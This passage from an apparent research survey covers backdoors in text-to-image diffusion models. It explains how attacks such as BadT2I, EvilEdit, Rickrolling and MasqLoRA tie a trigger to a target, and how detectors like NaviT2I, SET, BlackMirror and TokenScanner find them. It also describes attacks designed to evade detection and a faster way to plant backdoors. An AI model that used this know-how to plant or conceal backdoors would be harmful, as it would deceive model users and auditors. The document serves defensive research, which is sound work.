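where $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise left, and $\alpha$ is a lower limit on how probable each picture is under each prompt. When little noise is left, the picture itself already determines what the clean version should look like, so the prompt adds almost nothing. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible pictures, and it applies to any two prompts. It helps explain why a trigger has to act early, but it doesn't explain why a trigger should change the denoiser's activity more than an ordinary word does.

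Their detector, NaviT2I, runs only the first denoising step. It replaces each word in turn with padding, leaving out very common words such as "the", and measures how much the outputs of the denoiser's layers change. For attention and other linear layers, this is the average absolute change over all the outputs. For convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods of the image, the method first averages each channel over the image and then compares the averages. With $\delta_\ell$ for the change in layer $\ell$ and $c_k$ for the text embedding after masking word $k$, the score for that word is

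$$V_k = \frac{\sum_\ell \delta_\ell(c, c_k)}{\lVert c - c_k \rVert_2}$$

Dividing by the change in the text embedding corrects for words that carry a lot of meaning. This correction should be especially useful for denoiser-side backdoors, where the trigger barely changes the embedding. The prompt's score is the highest $V_k$ divided by the average of the others, leaving out the top quarter, so the detector flags prompts in which one word has a much higher $V_k$ than the rest.

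Zhai and colleagues used only benign prompts to set the threshold, which is 1.2 standard deviations above those prompts' average score. The table shows some of their results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Target | Attack | AUROC, T2IShield (CDA) | AUROC, NaviT2I | Accuracy, NaviT2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Rickrolling | 94.1% | 99.9% | 91.2% |
| Whole image | VillanDiffusion, trigger "kitty" | 92.6% | 98.9% | 94.5% |
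| Style | Rickrolling | 80.2% | 99.8% | 91.8% |
| Patch | BadT2I, invisible character | 62.1% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Patch | BadT2I, trigger sentence | 70.7% | 89.7% | 79.2% |
| Object | Personalization | 68.5% | 99.8% | 95.6% |
| Object | EvilEdit | 57.8% | 85.5% | 71.7% |

NaviT2I did better on every attack and kept most of its accuracy when the target was only part of the picture. It was weaker on the trigger sentence "I like this photo.", perhaps because masking one word leaves most of the trigger in place. Test prompts had about six words to mask, so the detector needed about seven passes through the denoiser, compared with 50 for a full generation. It took 1.2 seconds per prompt, a sixth of T2IShield's time.

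Which layers best reveal the trigger depends on the attack. A U-Net shrinks the image features, processes them at low resolution in its middle layers and then enlarges them. Using only the shrinking layers, Zhai and colleagues detected the trigger with an AUROC of 88.3% for EvilEdit and 75.9% for the patch triggered by an invisible character. Using only the middle layers, they got 76.3% for EvilEdit and 96.6% for the patch. Convolutional layers alone did about as well as attention layers alone, although they never process the text directly. The trigger's effect has therefore already spread well beyond cross-attention by the end of the first step.

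The method also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose denoiser is a transformer. It detected Rickrolling backdoors with an AUROC of 99.9% when the target was a whole image and 82.8% when it was a style. But Rickrolling puts the backdoor in a text encoder, so the test doesn't show how a trigger stored in a transformer denoiser would behave.

### Scaling the attention scores

The detectors described so far leave the denoiser's calculation as it is. In April 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, introduced SET, which disturbs the calculation and measures the response. It multiplies the attention scores by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

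$$R^{\lambda} = \mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V, \qquad S = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}$$

A factor above one concentrates attention on the tokens with the highest scores, and a factor below one spreads it more evenly. Li and colleagues found that the output $R^\lambda$ changed by different amounts for triggered and benign prompts.

They illustrate the reason with an image position that attends to only two tokens. If the tokens have scores $a$ and $b$, weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, and values $v_1$ and $v_2$, the output's sensitivity to scaling is

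$$\left.\frac{dR^\lambda}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda=1} = p_1\,p_2\,(a-b)\,(v_1-v_2)$$

Suppose two tokens' values differ by 1. If their scores differ by 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the sensitivity to scaling is 0.21. If the scores differ by 5, one token has over 99% of the weight, and the sensitivity is only 0.03. A trigger can therefore make the output less sensitive to scaling if it dominates the attention, but may make it more sensitive if it competes with other words. Li and colleagues also say that the direction of the difference depends on the attack, so a detector can't rely on flagging large responses.

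The SET paper proves that if triggered and benign prompts have different average sensitivities, their average responses also differ for any $\lambda$ close enough to 1. The proof assumes this difference in sensitivity, which a detector relies on, and doesn't explain why it exists. The result is also only about averages, which can differ even when the responses of many individual prompts overlap. In practice, SET uses the factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, most of which are far from 1.

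SET applies these factors during the first five denoising steps and records the change in the output of selected cross-attention layers. It also scales the denoiser's self-attention, through which image positions exchange information, to make the differences larger. A small network learns to map the responses from 1,000 benign prompts into a compact region, and SET flags any prompt whose response falls outside it. The detector needs no examples of triggers and can work even when a trigger doesn't dominate the image.

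Some attacks are designed to weaken the signals that detectors find in attention maps. One of them, from *Trigger without Trace* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a sentence's syntax as the trigger. SET detected that attack with an AUROC of 92.9%, compared with 78.3% for the next best detector tested. SET averaged 95.1% over five attacks, and EvilEdit was again the hardest to detect, at 83.4%.

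These results depend heavily on the settings. With 1,200 benign training prompts instead of 1,000, the average AUROC fell from 95.1% to 44.5%, and with 1,500 it was 70.1%. Using the first three steps instead of five lowered it to 42.0%, and using seven lowered it to 68.3%. An AUROC well below 50% means that the detector rates benign prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. A reliable method should not get this much worse with 200 extra examples. Li and colleagues suggest that more benign samples can make the benign region too large, but the score partly recovers with 1,500. Unstable training or settings tuned to these particular attacks therefore seem more likely to me.

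The comparison with older detectors is also uncertain. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.8% for CDA on BadT2I, but Zhai and colleagues measured 62.1% with the invisible character as the trigger and a patch as the target, and Wang and colleagues measured 50.3% with objects as targets. The BadT2I backdoor in the SET experiment was probably much easier to detect, so SET's score of 99.9% on it is weak evidence of how well SET detects backdoors.

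### Results by type of target

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for online services that let people enter prompts and see images but don't give them access to the model's weights. A language model lists the objects in the prompt, and a second model that can process images lists the objects in the picture. If the prompt asks for a dog with an umbrella and the picture shows a cat, a tree and an umbrella, then the dog is missing and the cat and the tree are new.

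To find out which of these differences a backdoor caused, BlackMirror removes correctly drawn objects, such as the umbrella, from the prompt and generates five more pictures. If the cat keeps appearing, it is probably a target, while a tree that the model added by chance usually disappears. This second stage reduced the share of benign prompts wrongly flagged from 93% to 15% on average. The method handles patches and styles in a similar way. Like UFID, it relies on consistency across pictures, but only the target has to stay the same.

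The table shows F1 scores by target. Li and colleagues measured T2IShield, NaviT2I and BlackMirror on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The GrainPS scores come from the earlier tests by Xu and colleagues.

| Target | Attack | T2IShield | GrainPS | NaviT2I | BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | VillanDiffusion | 88.6% | 93.1% | 87.1% | 80.0% |
| Whole prompt | Rickrolling | 69.7% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 98.0% |
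| Object | BadT2I | 44.0% | – | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Object | EvilEdit | 42.9% | 86.9% | 68.9% | 85.7% |
| Object | Personalization | 69.7% | 88.4% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Patch | BadT2I | 22.2% | – | 92.9% | 90.6% |
| Style | Rickrolling | 35.6% | – | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| Style | BadT2I | 5.9% | – | 88.4% | 85.7% |

T2IShield works well only for the fixed image, as its dominance assumption suggests. Li and colleagues measured its score for personalization at 69.7%, while Xu and colleagues measured 20.4%, so small differences in the table are not very meaningful.

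EvilEdit is the hardest attack for NaviT2I to detect in both sets of tests. A possible reason is that the denoiser receives a zebra's keys and values, so its activity in the first step may look ordinary. GrainPS and BlackMirror can still detect the mismatch because they compare the result with what the words should mean. But this can't be the whole explanation, because NaviT2I detects Rickrolling's style triggers well, and those also lead a clean denoiser to draw something it could already draw.

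Triggers would be much rarer in everyday use than in these balanced tests. If one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, then at the average rates Li and colleagues measured, BlackMirror would flag about 160 benign prompts for every triggered prompt it caught, and NaviT2I would flag about 110.

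## Do the trigger and the target share one representation?

A trigger and the name of its target start out as different tokens, and both end in a picture of the same thing. Somewhere between prompt and picture, their paths have to meet. They could meet at three places:

- **Shared embedding:** the text encoder gives the triggered prompt nearly the same vectors as a prompt that names the target.
- **Shared keys and values:** the two text embeddings stay apart, but the projections in cross-attention turn them into the same keys and values.
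- **Separate route:** even the keys and values differ, and the rest of the denoiser has learned another way to reach the same kind of picture.

BadT2I, EvilEdit and VillanDiffusion leave the text encoder unchanged, so in these attacks the trigger and the target can share a representation only from cross-attention onward.

Whether the trigger and target can share a representation also depends on the type of target. A trigger for cats can share the embedding of the word "cat". Probably no wording describes an exact patch of pixels, so a trigger for a patch may have no target embedding to share.

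A trigger that turns dogs into cats may modify the word "dog" rather than mean "cat" by itself. BadT2I's attention maps suggested that its trigger works this way. If so, the fair comparison is between the representations of "dog" in a triggered prompt and "cat" in a benign one.

The table shows what to expect under each possibility. The last column covers the case where someone has edited cross-attention, with a method such as UCE, so that the target's name no longer produces the target.

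| Where the paths meet | Text embeddings of triggered and target prompts | Keys and values | After the target is erased in cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared embedding | Nearly the same | Nearly the same, even in a clean denoiser | The trigger fails too |
| Shared keys and values | As different as in a clean model | Nearly the same, but only in the backdoored denoiser | The trigger still works, unless the eraser also finds its embedding |
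| Separate route | As different as in a clean model | Different | The trigger still works |

UCE gives the target's embedding a new output. A trigger also gets that output if it shares the target's embedding, and otherwise keeps its old one.

### Measurements on embeddings, keys and values

Rickrolling trains the encoder to match the trigger's embedding to the target's, so one would expect them to share an embedding. Textual inversion is more interesting because its loss only measures whether the model produces the right pictures. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, tied "beautiful car" to four pictures of a Chow Chow, a breed of dog, and used t-SNE to plot the trigger among all the words in CLIP's vocabulary. Before the attack, "beautiful car" lay close to phrases like "beautiful automobile", and afterwards it lay next to "chow chow". Training on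 pictures had apparently moved the trigger's embedding close to the one the model already had for the target's name.

This evidence comes from one trigger in one two-dimensional map. Textual inversion usually starts from the vector of a rough description. If that was "dog" here, the trigger started fairly close to where it ended up. A Chow Chow is also a convenient target because the breed has a name. A trigger for one particular dog might end up farther from any existing word.

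Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion make the attention maps of the words in a triggered prompt similar to one another, but Chew and colleagues found that textual inversion doesn't. VillanDiffusion can't produce a shared embedding and textual inversion seems to, so similarity between attention maps doesn't reliably show whether the trigger and target share one.

The trigger and the target can also share a representation only partly. In Wang and colleagues' t-SNE plot of Hydra's backdoors, triggered prompts moved out of their source concept's cluster and towards the target's region. Hydra's training pulls them towards the target, but its classifier also pushes the different backdoors apart, so a complete merger would be surprising.

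The main evidence about keys and values is the EvilEdit plot described earlier, in which the values for "cat" lay among those for "gun". Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for BadT2I. It would need only the model's weights and a few prompts, and it would show whether BadT2I's trigger and target share keys and values.

### Erasing the target under its own name

*Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the predictions about erasure. The researchers planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then applied six published erasure methods. These methods were meant to remove the target but had no information about the trigger. The study compared links between trigger and target in the text encoder, in the key and value projections, and throughout the denoiser.

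The table shows how often the trigger still produced an erased object, such as a bird or a ship. An image classifier with ten classes labeled the images, so a success rate of about 10% means the trigger no longer works.

| Erasure method | What it changes | Link in text encoder | Link in keys and values | Link throughout denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Key and value projections | 9.8% | 92.0% | 94.2% |
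| RECE | The same, with a search for other ways to reach the target | 12.1% | 6.3% | 94.4% |
| MACE | Denoiser, partly through LoRA | 13.0% | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| ESD | Denoiser | 8.5% | 38.0% | 70.8% |
| Receler | Denoiser, with a search for prompts that still work | 11.9% | 11.7% | 34.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder, with a similar search | 82.8% | 44.1% | 61.6% |

The encoder-side trigger failed against all five methods that change the denoiser, as expected if the trigger and the target share an embedding. Once the denoiser no longer generates a bird from the embedding of "bird", it doesn't matter which tokens produced that embedding.

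AdvUnlearn retrains the text encoder but not the denoiser, so that the target's name no longer produces its old embedding. The trigger's tokens apparently still produced that embedding, and the denoiser could still generate an image from it. The trigger and the target therefore led to the same encoder output through partly different steps.

UCE had little effect on the link between trigger and target in the keys and values. In a second experiment, with celebrities as targets, the trigger linked in this way produced the right person in 74.0% of images before erasure and 68.9% after UCE. Both results fit the prediction for shared keys and values.

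RECE repeats the kind of edit UCE makes and also searches for other embeddings that lead to the erased concept. In a model where the trigger and target share keys and values, the trigger's embedding is one of these. The search seems to have found it, since the trigger's success rate fell to 6.3%. The search had no noticeable effect when the link was spread throughout the denoiser. In the celebrity experiment, a model treated with RECE drew the person in 79.7% of images when the prompt contained the trigger and in 8.8% when it contained the person's name.

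This contrast is the best available evidence that the trigger works by a separate route. If the trigger had produced the target's keys and values, RECE would have had a good chance of finding it. But the search could have missed the trigger for another reason, and Braun and colleagues did not compare the keys and values directly.

Some results fit the predictions less well. AdvUnlearn roughly halved the success of the link in the keys and values, although there is no obvious reason it should affect a trigger whose embedding differs from the target's. Perhaps its search changes the encoder so broadly that the trigger's embedding also moves, and the edited projections no longer map it to the target. The link mostly survived MACE for objects, but for celebrities it had notable success only against UCE and, to a lesser degree, ESD.

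The pattern was similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1. After erasure, the encoder-side trigger almost never worked, while the link throughout the denoiser worked in 71% to 91% of images. But when ESD erased a celebrity from a model with an encoder-side backdoor, the trigger never worked, while the celebrity's own name still worked in 56% of images, compared with 13% in a model without a backdoor. ESD would have affected the name and the trigger equally if their embeddings were identical, so the embeddings must not have fully matched.

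Braun and colleagues also planted backdoors in FLUX, which has a transformer denoiser, and used ESD and UCE to remove nudity. Compared with erased models without a backdoor, the number of exposed body parts in the images rose by 4% on average when the link was in the text encoder, 41% when it was in the attention projections and 181% when it ran through the whole denoiser. So the depth of the link seems to matter in transformers too, although the experiment doesn't show where the paths meet inside one.

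If a trigger still produces the target after erasure, it has a path to the target that the eraser didn't block, but that path may not be separate all the way through. The trigger and the word "bird" could both rely on the same later layers to generate feathers, and the eraser may have disconnected only the word. Researchers would have to examine the denoiser's activity directly to find out.

### Rewriting a concept in other words

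Conceptor, a method by Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, expresses a concept as a weighted mix of vocabulary words. It starts with 100 pictures that the model has drawn of the concept, such as a nurse. A small network $f$ then learns a weight for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary, based on the token's input vector $w_i$. The 50 tokens with the highest weights form a new input vector:

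$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} f(w_i)\,w_i, \qquad f(w_i) \ge 0$$

Training uses the ordinary denoising loss, so the mix has to reproduce the pictures. A second, much smaller term keeps the 50-word mix close to the mix of the whole vocabulary. The method resembles textual inversion, except that the learned vector must be a sum of existing words, which makes it readable.

The mixes can include unexpected words. The mix for a construction crane included "stork", and lowering the weight of "stork" changed the crane's shape. The model had used both meanings of "crane" in a single object.

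Chefer and colleagues tested Conceptor on 188 concepts. Pictures from the mixes had an FID of 9.8 relative to the original pictures, compared with 18.2 for the next best method and 7.1 between two sets of originals. In a user study with 160 responses, 70% preferred Conceptor's words to those of two other methods. When the researchers changed the training pictures and the starting weights, 72% to 80% of the ten most important words stayed the same.

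Applied to pictures from a triggered prompt, Conceptor could show whether a cat produced by a backdoor still contains some "dog". It could also test the idea that a patch has no words, because no mix should then reproduce it. (The trigger itself would have to be left out of the vocabulary, or the method could simply choose it.)

However, Conceptor can't distinguish the three possibilities, because it learns from finished images and never uses the trigger's embedding or the activity the trigger causes. If all three kinds of backdoor produced the same cat images, Conceptor would find much the same words for each.

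A word's effect also depends on the rest of the mix, so each one needs careful interpretation. On its own, "link" produces the video-game character Link, but in the mix for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides of the picture.

### Switching features on and off

Sparse autoencoders work on the activity itself. A layer of the denoiser outputs a long vector $h$ for each image position, and its individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of feature vectors $f_1, \dots, f_m$ and approximates each output as a sum of a few of them:

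$$h \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j f_j, \qquad \text{with most } s_j = 0$$

Researchers can then look at which image regions activate a feature to find out what it represents. They can also add or subtract the feature's vector while the model generates an image and see what changes.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained such autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in one step. The autoencoders learned 5,120 features for each of four blocks that contain cross-attention, using activity from 1.5 million prompts.

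One experiment tested whether the features affect the picture by using pairs of images generated from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. Adding the features most characteristic of the pig while generating the bunny image, and removing some of the bunny's own, produced an image with visible traits of both animals.

The full test had 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit. For a given amount of change to the picture, transferring features brought it closer to the other prompt than transferring single neurons or whole activations did, except in edits that deleted an object. Transferring whole activations also worked well, so the features' main advantage is that they are easier to interpret.

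Most of the features for changing objects came from one block, and most of those for colour, material and style came from another. If a trigger uses the model's existing features, an object trigger and a style trigger should show up mainly in different blocks.

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model used in many of the backdoor experiments above. They trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step generation. Features from the first step already gave a rough map of where the objects would be, although the model's predicted image at that point contained nothing recognisable. The mapped regions overlapped with the real ones by 0.26 on average, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

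The effect of changing features depended on the stage of image generation. Early on, Tinaz and colleagues could move a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the picture. Midway through, they could change the style but no longer the layout, and near the end they could change only fine texture.

The features can contain the layout before a person can see it, so unfinished pictures are weak evidence about when a trigger acts. These results therefore cast doubt on a conclusion about Hydra. Wang and colleagues saw the target emerge gradually in unfinished pictures and concluded that the trigger does not abruptly take over in the early, noisy steps. The experiments that switched prompts partway through generation are more informative, and they suggest that the trigger acts in the earliest steps.

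### The missing test

Sparse autoencoders could show where the paths from the trigger and the target word meet. The test would use a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 backdoored so that the trigger produces a cat, and run three prompts from the same noise: one about a dog, the same prompt with the trigger, and one about a cat. If the triggered prompt activated the usual cat features in the first blocks of the first denoising step, the paths would meet at or soon after cross-attention. If the trigger took a separate route, it should first activate features that the word "cat" does not. Later activity would be weaker evidence, because cat features should be active whenever the picture already shows a cat.

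The next step would be to switch off the cat features and see whether the trigger still works. If it does, the result would be hard to interpret in a U-Net, because Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the skip connections carry information around the blocks they edited. They expect transformer denoisers to avoid this problem.

Causal tracing could answer the same question without a dictionary of features. It copies one layer's activations from one run into another and checks whether the image changes. Copying from a triggered run into a benign one would show which layers are enough to produce the target.

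*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) applies this method to clean models. In the Stable Diffusion variants, knowledge about visual attributes was spread densely through the denoiser, but in SDXL only about 5% of the layers had a causal effect. The text encoder had a single decisive location only in models that use one CLIP encoder by itself. If triggers are spread out in the same way, copying one layer may not be enough, which would fit REDEditing's low success rates when it changed only one layer.

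No published study seems to have used sparse autoencoders or causal tracing on a backdoored text-to-image model, which would directly test whether the trigger and the target share one representation. Work on language models shows how this could be done. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs the same triggered prompts through a clean and a backdoored model and selects the features whose activity differs most.

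*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a language model in which a trigger switches the output to another language. Single features often detected the trigger almost perfectly, but their accuracy was a poor predictor of whether they caused the switch. Removing selected features suppressed the switch, and activating features linked to the trigger made the model respond to benign prompts in the target language, though mainly when that language was French. An image study would need the same kind of intervention, because a feature that responds to the trigger may have no effect on the image.

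The nearest experiment on an image-related model comes from image classification. In *C² Attack*, Hu, Liao and colleagues (2025) studied a CLIP image encoder they had fine-tuned to classify pictures. The trigger was a small pattern of black or white pixels, and the backdoor changed the predicted label. They used an existing method to list the five concepts most strongly associated with each of four attention heads, the units that calculate attention in parallel within a layer.

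Adding the trigger to the pictures left 17 of the 20 listed concepts unchanged in the clean model, but only 6 in the backdoored model. Two of the backdoored model's four heads had entirely new lists, one kept a single concept, and one kept its whole list. A trigger can therefore change which concepts are active in some parts of a network and leave other parts alone.

It is less clear that the trigger activated the target's concept. The new entries included "faucet", "manhole" and "fabric", which aren't specific to any one of the ten classes in the experiment. All four heads came from the last few layers, so the table can't show where the change began.

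## Can a trigger be found from the weights alone?

Most of the detectors described above need a prompt that contains the trigger. Someone deciding whether to install a downloaded LoRA has only the weights and doesn't know the trigger or the target.

Trying every word would be slow. CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so generating one picture for each would take about eight days at 14 seconds per picture, the speed in the T2IShield tests. Testing every ordered pair of tokens would take 2.5 billion pictures. The person checking the pictures would also have to recognise the target, which could be something as ordinary as a cat.

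In September 2026, Liu and Zhang presented TokenScanner, which calculates how strongly a LoRA's weights respond to each token in the vocabulary, without generating any pictures. This takes about 0.4 seconds for a LoRA that changes only the denoiser and 3.4 seconds if the scan includes the text encoder, not counting the time to load the model. The method requires the LoRA, its base model and a collection of benign LoRAs, but no examples of backdoored ones.

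### How training leaves a trace of the trigger

Take a single key or value projection $W$ with the LoRA's correction $\Delta W$. For a text vector $h$, its output is $y = (W + \Delta W)h$. Suppose training example $i$ contains the trigger. Write $h_i$ for the text vector at the trigger's position and $\delta_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output there. The gradient with respect to $\Delta W$ is then $\delta_i h_i^\top$, and each training step subtracts this matrix multiplied by the learning rate $\eta$. After $n$ triggered examples, the total is roughly

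$$\Delta W \approx -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i h_i^\top$$

The trigger's vector varies somewhat between captions because the text encoder mixes in the words before it. Liu and Zhang therefore split it into a part $\bar h$ that all the captions share and a remainder $\epsilon_i$:

$$\Delta W \approx -\eta \Bigl(\sum_i \delta_i\Bigr)\bar h^\top - \eta \sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i^\top$$

If the remainders are small or largely cancel out, only the first term matters. The LoRA's effect on any text vector $h$ is then

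$$\Delta W h \approx -\eta \Bigl(\sum_i \delta_i\Bigr)(\bar h \cdot h)$$

This has the same form as the rank-one edit in EvilEdit. The sum of the gradients determines which direction the output moves, and a word's overlap with $\bar h$ determines how far. The trigger should therefore move the output further than an unrelated word does.

To test this, Liu and Zhang varied the share of training prompts that contained the trigger, using one example of each attack. As the share rose, the trigger generally moved towards the top of their ranking of vocabulary tokens by response.

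The derivation has some gaps. The gradients add up only if the triggered examples push the output in similar directions, which is more likely for a fixed patch than for a variety of cats. The derivation also leaves out the benign examples, which keep ordinary words from building up an equally strong response. And it assumes that training changes $\Delta W$ directly, whereas LoRA trains two smaller matrices whose product is $\Delta W$. The derivation is therefore a good reason to look for a trace, but only tests on real LoRAs can show how reliable that trace is.

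### From token scores to a verdict

TokenScanner puts each token $w$ into four short templates, such as "a photo of" and "a landscape containing". Its score for the denoiser is

$$S_{\text{den}}(w) = \mathrm{median}\,\bigl(\lVert \Delta W_K h(w)\rVert_2\,\lVert \Delta W_V h(w)\rVert_2\bigr)$$

where $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$ are the changes to the key and value projections, and the median covers all the templates and cross-attention layers. If the LoRA also changes the text encoder, a second score measures how far it moves the token's output vector:

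$$S_{\text{enc}}(w) = \mathrm{median}\,\lVert h^{A}(w) - h^{b}(w)\rVert_2$$

Here $h^b$ comes from the base encoder and $h^A$ from the encoder with the LoRA. TokenScanner detected 58.6% of backdoored LoRAs when it scanned the tokens without a template for context, 95.0% with one template and 96.6% with four.

A LoRA trained on more data tends to have higher token scores in general, so a high score alone is not enough to identify a backdoor. For the denoiser, TokenScanner therefore measures how concentrated the scores are by dividing the sum of the five highest by the sum of the twenty highest. If all twenty are equal, the result is 0.25. If the top five are 10 each and the next fifteen are 2 each, it is 50/80, or about 0.63. For the text encoder, TokenScanner uses the highest token score.

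TokenScanner then converts each result into a percentile relative to benign LoRAs that change the same parts of the model. If a LoRA changes both the denoiser and the text encoder, TokenScanner uses the higher of its two percentiles. It flags the LoRA if this figure reaches the level that only the top 10% of benign LoRAs reach, so the false-alarm rate should be close to 10% by design.

### How well the scan works

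Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on 840 backdoored LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 840 popular LoRAs from public sharing sites, which they treated as benign. The backdoored ones came from seven attack settings, with 120 from each. MasqLoRA is the attack by Lyu and colleagues that uses triggers like "cool car". PoisonLoRA, another attack on LoRAs, uses either a common word or a secret keyword as its trigger.

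| Attack | What the LoRA changes | Backdoored LoRAs detected | Trigger ranked first | Trigger in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MasqLoRA, object | Both | 100% | 74.2% | 99.2% |
| MasqLoRA, style | Both | 100% | 82.5% | 100% |
| PoisonLoRA, common word | Denoiser | 95.8% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
| PoisonLoRA, secret keyword | Denoiser | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser | 80.0% | 86.7% | 98.3% |
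| Rickrolling, attribute | Text encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rickrolling, whole prompt | Text encoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All | | 96.55% | 89.40% | 99.40% |

The false-alarm rate was 10.95% and the AUROC was 95.96%. Liu and Zhang gave GrainPS and NaviT2I prompts that contained the trigger, but the two methods detected only 59.9% and 73.1% of the backdoored LoRAs, with more false alarms.

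The figures for finding the trigger use a somewhat lenient criterion. If a trigger has several tokens, finding any one of them counts as a success, so "cool" would be enough for "cool car".

VillanDiffusion was the hardest attack to detect. When Liu and Zhang used the highest token score instead of the ratio, TokenScanner detected all of the VillanDiffusion LoRAs. They rejected this version because those LoRAs were trained on much more data than the public ones, so the higher scores might have come from the extra data rather than the backdoor.

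Differences in training could distort the other results in a similar way. To check this, Liu and Zhang trained benign LoRAs with the same settings as the backdoored ones but without the backdoor objective, 120 for each attack where this was possible. TokenScanner flagged none of them, which is good evidence that it isn't just detecting the attackers' training settings. Liu and Zhang couldn't run this control for PoisonLoRA with a secret keyword, because that attack edits the weights of an existing LoRA directly.

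False alarms would still be a problem on a sharing site. If one LoRA in a hundred had a backdoor, TokenScanner would flag about 11 benign LoRAs for every backdoored one it caught. A stricter threshold halved the false-alarm rate to 5.2% but lowered detection to 84.3%. The list of candidate tokens may be more useful than the verdict, since generating pictures from five tokens takes only about a minute. In the VillanDiffusion test, this list contained the trigger in 98.3% of cases, even though TokenScanner flagged only 80% of the LoRAs.

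### Activation words look like triggers

Many ordinary LoRAs respond strongly to a particular word because they are trained with an activation word, which the user types to get the advertised character or style. This training produces the same kind of response as training on a hidden trigger. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, surveyed 63,288 public LoRAs. About a fifth had detailed training records, and 12.4% of those used a rare trigger word.

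Liu and Zhang encountered this problem with a second version of TokenScanner, which checks individual prompts. Across 15 attack settings, it detected 95.9% of triggered prompts on average, but only 69.0% and 75.6% for the two kinds of MasqLoRA. In the LoRA tests, the benign prompts included the LoRA's activation word, which also produced a strong response and so made the trigger stand out less.

A reviewer can't tell from the weights alone whether the publisher disclosed a word. They would have to compare the top candidates with the LoRA's description and then generate pictures from any words the description doesn't mention.

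The second version of TokenScanner also works on complete models if the clean base model is available to subtract. When the text encoder is unchanged, it uses only the changes to the key and value projections. With these alone, it detected every triggered prompt for two versions of BadT2I, one of which used a sentence as its trigger. BadT2I trains the whole denoiser, but this result suggests that at least part of the link between trigger and target is in the key and value projections. The result doesn't show whether the trigger gets the target's keys and values, because the score measures the size of the response but not its direction.

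### Fragments and neighbours of the trigger

The highest-ranked tokens were usually parts of the trigger or tokens with text vectors similar to the trigger's. For example, if the trigger is "fashion", "fashionable" may also score highly. Most of these tokens activate the backdoor too, and Liu and Zhang conclude that the training affects a small region of tokens, not just the exact trigger.

The formula above predicts this. If a neighbour's vector has the same length as the trigger's and a cosine similarity of 0.8 to it, the LoRA's response is 80% as strong. The formula has no threshold that would limit the response to the exact trigger word. Whether 80% is enough to produce the target depends on the rest of the denoiser, but in Rickrolling, the images followed the target fairly well even when the embeddings only partly matched.

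Neighbours probably also explain why common-word triggers ranked first less often than secret keywords or look-alike letters. An ordinary word has close neighbours in the vocabulary that can score slightly higher than the trigger.

The region's size depends on the training, and counterexamples can shrink it, as the protected fragments did for SemBD. So a model can store a precise link, but ordinary backdoor training does little to produce one. Liu and Zhang support their claim with example pictures from five attack settings but don't report how often each neighbour worked, so the region's typical size is unknown.

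Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, two models with transformer denoisers, using two of the attacks with two triggers each. It achieved full detection at a false-alarm rate of 10%, except with the trigger "pass=9071". That trigger raised the scores of more than 900 other tokens, so the five highest scores were not much higher than the next fifteen. Using the 1,000 highest scores instead of the top five restored full detection, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know that this attack needs a different setting.

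An imprecise link mostly helps an auditor, who can find the backdoor through a neighbour of the trigger without knowing the trigger itself. The imprecision also makes accidental activation more likely, which an attacker would want to avoid.

### Changes concentrated in some weights and time steps

The derivation predicts that backdoor training concentrates changes in particular directions. *STEDiff*, an ICLR 2026 study of backdoors, reports a similar effect, which it calls the "enrichment phenomenon". It reports that gradients build up abnormally in some of the weights when a backdoor is planted, and that only a limited set of time steps are critical to the training.

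The study uses these findings to build an attack and a detector. The attack, STEBA, plants backdoors up to 15 times faster and with 82% less graphics memory, which suggests much of the usual training is unnecessary. The detector, STEDF, combines the build-up in the weights with differences between time steps and detects up to 99.8% of backdoors.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* includes an outside test of STEDF on Stable Diffusion 1.5. STEDF's accuracy in separating triggered from benign prompts was 99.3% for BadT2I, 98.0% for EvilEdit, 97.5% for MasqLoRA and 96.2% for Rickrolling, but only 89.3% for STEBA. Perhaps STEBA leaves a fainter trace because it omits unnecessary training. These results are less relevant to someone who has only the weights, because the test used prompts that contained the trigger.

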